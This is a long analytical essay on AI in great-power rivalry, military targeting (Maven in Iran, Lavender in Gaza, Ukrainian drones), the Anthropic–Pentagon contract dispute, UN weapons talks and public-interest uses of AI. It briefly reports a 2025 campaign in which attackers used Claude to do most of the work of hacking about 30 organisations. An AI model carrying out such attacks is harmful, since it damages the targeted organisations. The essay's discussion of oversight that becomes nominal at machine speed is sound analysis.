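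The pessimistic conclusion is most convincing if one country's restraint would hardly change the risk because the other will go ahead anyway, and less convincing if each country adds a risk of its own. For example, if two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 9.75 per cent. A country that holds back alone would cut this to 5 per cent, a reduction that matters more the worse the disaster would be.

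Rivals can also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out that models such as Claude Mythos have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that people could misuse a Chinese or American model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Banks in both countries would benefit from limits on who can use such a model. But these limits would leave each government free to delegate as much to AI as it liked.

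### Rivalry and better advice

Faster development improves decision support as well as agents, because the same model can often serve as either. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the American government presents its Genesis Mission as part of a race it intends to win. The mission unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to science. A model that predicts how a new battery material will behave helps a chemist decide what to make next. But the order that launched the mission also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses.

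The competition for influence abroad also helps other countries. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting them with open-source AI. The American plan also encourages companies to publish their models. A hospital in a poor country can run such a model on its own computers to advise its doctors, without paying a Chinese or American company for each question.

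Rivalry puts the most pressure on states to let AI act without human approval where an opponent can act within minutes, as in an attack on a power grid. In slower work, a state gains more from a better decision than from a quicker one. An energy ministry may take five years to plan and build a power line, so it has little reason to skip the afternoon an official spends checking the AI's recommended route.

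## Who decides when armed forces use AI?

Armed forces face opponents who can act within minutes, and they already use AI to help choose what to attack. In most documented cases a person formally approves each strike, so the AI system counts as decision support. Whether that person really decides depends on how many targets they must approve, what information they can see and how much time they have.

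### Analysing, proposing and attacking

Some military AI systems only analyse intelligence. They pick out vehicles in drone footage or summarise intercepted messages, and an analyst interprets the results. Other systems propose buildings or people to attack, and often rank them. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets themselves once someone has switched them on.

A small change is enough to turn analysis into a proposal. A program that labels every lorry in a video is analysing. If it also ranks them by how likely they are to carry missiles, it is giving an officer a proposed order of attack.

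Weapons that attack by themselves are older than modern AI. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that automated air defences already complete attacks without human intervention, though only within narrow limits that people set in advance. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision that a person has made. For Summers, the new development is software that judges what to hit, faster than anyone can question it.

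### One target, from sensor to strike

In Summers's example, intelligence has located a senior commander in a compound in a densely populated area. The commander is responsible for the deaths of scores of allied troops. The table shows a simplified chain of decisions about such a target.

| Step | What an AI system can do | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Choose which footage and calls deserve attention | Very little, because nobody sees what the system left out |
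| Identification | Match a face, voice or phone to the commander | The original recording, and how old it is |
| Proposal | Recommend the compound and rank it against other targets | Whether the evidence supports the recommendation |
| Review | Estimate civilian deaths, suggest a weapon and a time | Whether the attack would be lawful, and whether it would be wise |
| Approval | Present the file to the officer in charge | Everything above, if there is time |
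| Attack | Steer the weapon | Whether anything has changed, if someone can still call the weapon off |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Whom the strike actually killed |

In British forces, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike can still split a coalition, or turn local people against the troops who rely on them for information. Summers notes that no fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike should go ahead.

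An early mistake can get through every later check. If the system has matched the wrong man's phone to the commander, the lawyer may correctly estimate civilian deaths for a compound where the commander has never been. The officer who approves the strike gets most of the public attention, but depends on everyone earlier in the process and may see only a name, a location and an estimate.

### Maven and the war with Iran

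Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts sensor data, maps and intelligence reports on one screen and helps staff move from detecting a target to striking it.

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Shared equally among 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds per decision. This figure is based on a goal, not on how fast anyone works in a war.

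The best-known accuracy figures are also old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures measure object recognition, and newer versions of Maven may do much better.

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By then Maven ran Anthropic's Claude, and Summers writes that it helped to generate and prioritise targets "at a pace inconceivable even just five years ago". He links to a *Washington Post* article of 4 March, in which unnamed sources said the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

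Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

American forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, and planners can choose fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, so this rate doesn't show how long people took to approve each target. To test Cooper's statement, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each of Maven's proposals, how many they rejected and how many were wrong.

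### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. It said American forces were attacking a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which had once included the school building, and that officers had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

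If this is right, the strike resulted from bad data that nobody corrected. Maven produced targets in this campaign, but the findings don't show whether it proposed the school that was hit or whether Claude handled the data.

Critics can reasonably suspect that the pace of the campaign left staff too little time to notice the mistake, but showing this would require evidence of who reviewed this target, when, and with what information. The preliminary findings came through unnamed officials, and a full inquiry could change them.

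### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's systems have drawn more detailed allegations. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the army's AI had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier Gaza war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

Another system, Lavender, rates people. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 per cent of the people marked were not militants.

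If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths. At 20 seconds each, one person could check every name in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot inspect the list, so they have to weigh several officers' testimony against the statement of an army with an obvious interest in the answer.

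If the officers are right, their approval was nominal. Confirming that a target was a man would catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a man listed because he had inherited a militant's old phone.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine's best-documented use of AI, a person chooses the target. A pilot selects a vehicle on a screen, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

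Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If a bus pulls up beside the target vehicle in the last few seconds, nobody can turn the drone away. This is like firing a shell, which can't be recalled either, and is quite different from using a machine that chooses its own targets.

There is weaker evidence that some drones have also attacked targets without a person's approval. In 2023, the Ukrainian drone maker Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had done so on a small scale. Saker has commercial reasons to say this, and it gave no figures that others could check.

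| | What the AI does | Targets | Human review | Errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iran | Proposes and ranks | Over 1,000 hit in a day, Maven's share unknown | Length unknown | Unknown | Official statements, unnamed sources |
| Lavender in Gaza | Marks people as militants | Up to 37,000 marked | About 20 seconds, by one account | About 10% | Officers' testimony, which the army disputes |
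| Lock-on drones in Ukraine | Steers to a target the pilot chose | Unknown | Before lock-on | 20–30% miss | A researcher's estimates |
| Saker's drones | Selects and attacks | A small number | None | Unknown | The manufacturer's claim |

### Precision and civilian harm

Supporters of military AI argue that it can spare civilians. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) describes how fatigue, distress and mental overload slow drone pilots' reactions and lead to mistakes. Software doesn't get tired or want revenge, so supporters conclude that autonomous weapons could make war more humane, although Zampaglione and Castro themselves have serious ethical and legal concerns.

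"Precision" can mean hitting what one aims at or aiming at the right thing. The figures from Ukraine are good evidence that AI helps weapons hit their targets, but they don't show whether it helps people choose better ones. At Minab, according to the preliminary account, the weapon hit where officers had aimed it.

AI could also help choose targets. By comparing each proposed target with recent satellite images, it might detect a playground on a site that an old database still lists as a naval base. But a system that relied on the old database for its targets would repeat the mistake faster than any officer could.

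Even if AI makes each strike less likely to hit the wrong target, total harm can rise because armed forces attack more. The expected number of civilian deaths is

N × [e × w + (1 − e) × r]

where N is the number of strikes and e is the share that hit a wrong target. The average number of civilians killed is w in those strikes and r in the others.

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10 per cent hit the wrong target. A wrong strike kills five civilians on average and a correct one kills one, so the strikes kill 140 civilians. If AI halves the error rate, the total falls to 120. But if AI also finds five times as many targets and the army strikes them all, the total rises to 600, even though the average strike kills fewer civilians.

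Supporters can reply that the extra strikes might end the war sooner. That may be true in some wars, but a lower error rate alone can't prove it.

The number of civilians killed in strikes on correctly chosen targets also depends on how many deaths commanders accept. In the *+972* testimony, officers said that in the early weeks the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The army denied having such a policy. If the officers are right, people set that limit, and a more accurate system would not have changed it.

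AI may plausibly reduce civilian harm for a given number of strikes, but it is unproven that it does so over whole campaigns. To prove it, armed forces would have to count the civilians they kill. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm, which makes it hard to tell whether new technology is reducing that harm.

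### Speed and judgement

Others worry that AI moves too fast for human approval to mean much. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that involve AI. Summers agrees that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight, and he wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, which judgements must stay human.

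AI can speed up targeting and still leave time for human judgement. If it cuts the time needed to prepare a target file from ten hours to one, staff could spend the nine hours saved checking that file or preparing nine more. Commanders can make that choice when the target is a bridge or a barracks. If it is a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes, there may be no time to check, with or without AI.

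In war, commanders have strong reasons to use AI to process more targets rather than to check each one more carefully. The Gaza testimony is the best evidence that some have done so, without any real review. For Iran, the evidence is mainly the number of strikes, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checked them.

Armed forces could test whether staff notice wrong targets by planting some, such as schools with old military labels, in an exercise run at wartime pace. If staff missed most of them, it would be unfair to hold them personally responsible for missing similar errors in a war, because they would have no real chance of noticing them.

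### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026, Anthropic's attempt to limit what its AI, Claude, could do in war became a public dispute with the American government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. As written, neither prohibition stopped Claude from proposing targets for a person to approve.

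In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Rosen reports in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the strategy behind the order held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

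Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

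Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The war with Iran began a day later, with Claude still in use. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 4 March. Liang (2026) notes in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that it would also keep defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

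### Each side's reasons

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. Amodei said that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would remain even if Claude never made a mistake.

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

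Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

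The Pentagon's best practical argument is that a commander with a missile ten minutes away cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But this is a reason to reject a contract that might require such a call and buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon was free to do. Anthropic also had no technical way to stop a strike, because it could not see the Pentagon's requests or shut down a model after delivering it.

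Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a private company answers to its owners and customers, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for public rules on AI in war. But until those rules exist, the phrase "any lawful use" offers limited protection, because the main American policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

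OpenAI accepted the clause, but its agreement reportedly still prohibits using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. Neither side has released the contract, so it is hard to say how much it differs from what Anthropic wanted.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

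Lin also found that the law in that case, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, did not fit Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't assess them the way it assesses ordinary hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

The ruling did not end the exclusion. A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

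On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not reach a company that openly enforced its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

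According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The second designation remains in force while the case is pending. Neither court had to decide whether an AI system may choose whom to kill.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

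Developers must test the weapons realistically. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases against sudden attacks.

A Ukrainian drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen would count as semi-autonomous under this directive. Target-recommendation software such as Maven does not count as a weapon under it, so it needs no such review. The rule therefore applies mainly to the last steps before a strike, although much of the target selection happens earlier. Formally, an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has selected the target. Rosen similarly argues that neither law nor policy has adequately addressed the harm to civilians from systems that only support decisions.

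People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating for this reason. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that does not make them law (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). We can't tell from the name how much the command's weapons will decide, because the military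 also uses "autonomous" for drones that only navigate by themselves.

### Britain's targeting web

Britain promised in its 2025 defence review to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. It would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces, so a drone could find a target and a ship or aircraft could strike it soon afterwards.

British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American "appropriate", this leaves open how much involvement is required. Overton is concerned about human control and civilian casualties under the plans. If the web delivers a target in two minutes, the legal and policy advisers will have to work faster, or commanders will have to decide some questions in advance. A government could, for example, rule out strikes near hospitals before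 a war, but it can't foresee every ally a strike might offend.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

That attempt failed on 21 November after an all-night session, according to a *Guardian* account summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI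 killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States could refuse to join, as they did then. A treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would also not cover systems like Maven and Lavender, unless it defined human control by what the person can check and how much time they have to do so.

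## Are AI's uses mainly in the public interest?

Choosing military targets is among the most disputed uses of AI, but most people use it for much more ordinary things. A use is in the public interest if its main benefits go to the public at large. We can identify such uses by asking what they are for, who benefits and whom they harm.

An AI user's purpose alone is a poor guide to whether the use serves the public interest. Suppose a drug company uses AI to find a new antibiotic because it wants to make money. Patients recover, and fewer infections spread to people who never bought the drug. If the company then uses AI to find doctors it can persuade to overprescribe the antibiotic, its owners gain but resistant bacteria spread. Public agencies can also do harm while pursuing a public purpose.

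Commercial AI already seems to be worth a lot to the people who use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes research on how much Americans would accept to give up generative AI for a month. Their answers imply an annual benefit of $172 billion, up from $112 billion the year before. The report also cites an estimate that innovators have historically kept only about 3 per cent of the benefits of major technologies.

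However, the benefit is very uneven. The average user valued a month of AI at $125, but the median was $11.40, so the half of users who valued it least account for less than 5 per cent of the total. The method also counts only the value to users. A fraudster who would demand a large sum to give up AI adds to the $172 billion, and his victims' losses are not subtracted.

### Advice and action on both sides

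Whether a use serves the public is a separate matter from whether the AI advises or acts.

| | AI advises | AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly serves the public | Software that helps staff decide Social Security disability claims | Togo's emergency payments to poor people |
| Disputed or harmful | The "Hurricane Score" in American immigration enforcement | A 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude |

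*AI in Action*, a US government summary of its AI uses, includes the disability software. In Togo, during the pandemic, the government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images and phone records to estimate who was poorest. The system then sent those people money by phone without an official deciding each case.

The Hurricane Score estimates how likely an immigrant on supervised release is to abscond, and officers use it when deciding how closely to monitor that person. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists it as deployed and as affecting people's rights. People will disagree about whether it serves the public, depending on whether they want stricter enforcement or think the monitoring is excessive. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is easier to judge. Anthropic said that attackers it linked to the Chinese state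 had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

If Togo had required an official to approve each payment, its system would have advised officials instead of acting on its own, and would have helped the same people more slowly.

### What people ask chatbots for

If "mainly" refers to the number of uses, chatbots matter most. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. Chatbot companies' usage records divide conversations by purpose.

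| | Work | Personal or other non-work | Coursework |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | 47% | 53% | Not separated |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 27% | 73% | Not separated |
| Claude, November 2025 | About 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Claude, February 2026 | About 46% | 42% | 12% |

The ChatGPT figures come from Chatterji and colleagues, and the Claude figures from Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Work messages on ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, so work's share fell. It kept falling until December 2025, as Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and other use as continuing past trends. The ChatGPT figures leave out business accounts, so they understate work use. Coursework on Claude fell partly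 because of winter holidays.

None of these categories matches the public interest. The work category includes both a nurse's notes and a company's advertising. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 80 per cent of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work. OpenAI lists health documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on ChatGPT. Better records may help patients, or may only save a clinic money.

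Personal use is just as mixed. It rises from about 35 per cent of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people more often seek emotional support, medical information and investment advice. About a tenth of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching. This is probably the best candidate for a wider public benefit, because people benefit from having educated neighbours and colleagues, but the records do not show how much anyone learned.

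By number of uses, AI mainly helps individuals with their own affairs. Most chatbot use is probably in the public interest if small private benefits to a billion people count as a public benefit. But if a use has to help someone other than the user, we can't tell from the records whether most use qualifies.

The benefits are spreading, though unevenly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries, where it started lowest. By contrast, Claude's use has become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share, adjusted for population, rising from 45 to 48 per cent.

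Companies also have commercial reasons to encourage personal use. OpenAI was testing advertisements in February 2026, while Anthropic had promised not to run them. Advertising helps pay for free access, but a company that depends on it earns more when people spend longer talking to its chatbot, whether or not the conversation helps them.

### The American government's inventory

US federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses from 41 agencies, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The table groups the totals published in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

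| Purpose | Uses | Share of uses in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, IT, procurement and cybersecurity | 961 | 34% |
| Science | 758 | 26% |
| Health, public services and benefits | 478 | 17% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 10% |
| Energy, environment and transport | 210 | 7% |
| Other | 173 | 6% |

The table omits about 750 uses, and agencies often left the purpose blank. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* points out that the inventory also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The inventory therefore misses some of the most disputed uses.

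Science ranks so high largely because NASA changed what it reports. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mostly because it began to include research and development. If all 407 extra uses fall under science, removing them would cut science's share from 26 to 14 per cent.

Agencies differ greatly in what they use AI for.

| Agency | Uses | Share for one main public task |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 20% for health and medical services |
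| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 45% for health and medical services |
| Justice | 314 | 54% for law enforcement |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 36% for law enforcement |
| Social Security | 33 | 52% for services and benefits |

A list of uses counts a laboratory test and a chatbot for a whole department as one entry each. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to a White House budget official quoted by FedScoop. Of the listed uses with a known stage, only 1,040 are in operation, while 1,919 are pilots or have not started. At the Justice Department, law enforcement makes up an even larger share, 62 per cent, of the uses already in operation, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

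Nearly all these uses have an official public purpose, but it is harder to establish whether people can challenge them when they go wrong. Agencies classify 445 uses as "high-impact", which means they must test and monitor them and generally offer a way to appeal. They report an established appeal process for only 16 of these uses and one in progress for another 78. They say the requirement does not apply to 34, and give no answer for the remaining 317. AI Analytics rightly warns that a blank answer does not mean there is no appeal process. Still, Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the required information about how agencies limit the risks.

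The high-impact label covers only AI that forms the "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can exempt a system by describing it as advice. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, often for this reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision at all. The European court in the SCHUFA case faced the same problem with credit scores.

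Privacy protection is incomplete too. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that White House guidance does not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges experts identified.

Even complete records would not always settle whether a use of AI is in the public interest. Two tools at the health department look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A supporter and an opponent of the orders can agree on exactly what the tools do, but the supporter will see them as protecting taxpayers' money and the opponent will see them as taking help away from people who need it.

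### Where the money goes

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to the AI Index.

| Area | Private investment in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9% |
| Medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | $27.2 billion | 8% |
| Defence and drones | $6.7 billion | 2% |
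| Energy management | $4.6 billion | 1% |
| Education technology | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

The largest category of investment has no particular purpose yet, because the same data centre can run a hospital's diagnostic system or an advertising campaign. Among investments with a clear purpose, health received about four times as much as defence and drones.

Governments, not private investors, pay for most military technology. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, up from $225.9 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The request is twice what private investors put into health AI worldwide.

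The comparison is rough, because the request is not only for AI. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it would cover "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. The total request, including defences against drones, was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It is also only a request, and just $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarises the committee's bill, includes drones among its "significant investments", but a committee bill is not law.

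Funds set up for public-interest AI are tiny compared with private investment. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Later that year, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years through a programme called Humanity AI. If both reach their targets, they will spend about $600 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of private investment in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more, $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, but we cannot yet tell from that promise who will benefit.

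Spending on AI reflects the benefits people hope for rather than those they have received. A cheap program that sends flood warnings may do more good than an expensive one that nobody uses.

### Research that feeds surveillance

Research can show where a technology is heading before products appear. In a 2025 *Nature* study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents that built on them. In random samples of 100 of each, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025).

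The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds*. An earlier version of the study, Kalluri (2023), found that computer-vision research had contributed to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. In 83 per cent of countries and 74 per cent of institutions whose papers led to patents, most of those papers fed into surveillance patents.

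The researchers also criticise the field's papers for often referring to people as "objects" to be detected, which makes it harder for a reader to notice that the research could help someone watch a crowd.

This is strong evidence that surveillance is a normal use of the research rather than a rare misuse, but weaker evidence that the research mainly harms the public. Cars that brake for pedestrians and cameras that alert nurses when patients fall also extract data about people. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* mentions other uses of computer vision, including robotics, protein design and climate modelling. Companies patent many things they never build, and the fivefold rise partly reflects the growth of the field. The study also covers only one branch of AI, so its percentages do not apply to chatbots or weather forecasts.

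### Benefits that people have measured

Medicine has some of the best evidence of benefit. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI rated each scan's risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

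Finding more cancers helps only if they would have become dangerous. In later results from the Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, an encouraging difference that could be due to chance. The trial is still much better evidence of public benefit than Microsoft's high diagnostic scores, because it followed real patients.

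Weather forecasters now use AI daily. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the AI model outperformed the physics-based one by up to 20 per cent on many measures. Anyone who receives a more accurate storm warning can benefit without using AI themselves.

The effect on science as a whole is less clear. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, while research using AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Publications and citations help scientists' careers, but the public may gain less if everyone crowds into subjects that already have plenty of data.

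Togo's payments are an example of a public service using AI whose results have been measured. Researchers found that the AI method, which used phone data, wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. They estimated that it would leave out 9 to 35 per cent more than a complete social register, which Togo did not have.

A successful pilot of an AI office assistant may not lead to a better public service. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's trade department evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive. Citizens benefit only if officials use the time saved to answer more letters or make fewer mistakes.

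### Harms that people have measured

In 2025 the FBI recorded more than 22,000 complaints in which victims of internet crime mentioned AI. These victims reported losing about $893 million, roughly 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion reported lost to all internet crime. The true figure could be higher, because someone who hears a convincing copy of their daughter's voice may never learn that a computer made it. But some of the criminals would have stolen the money without AI.

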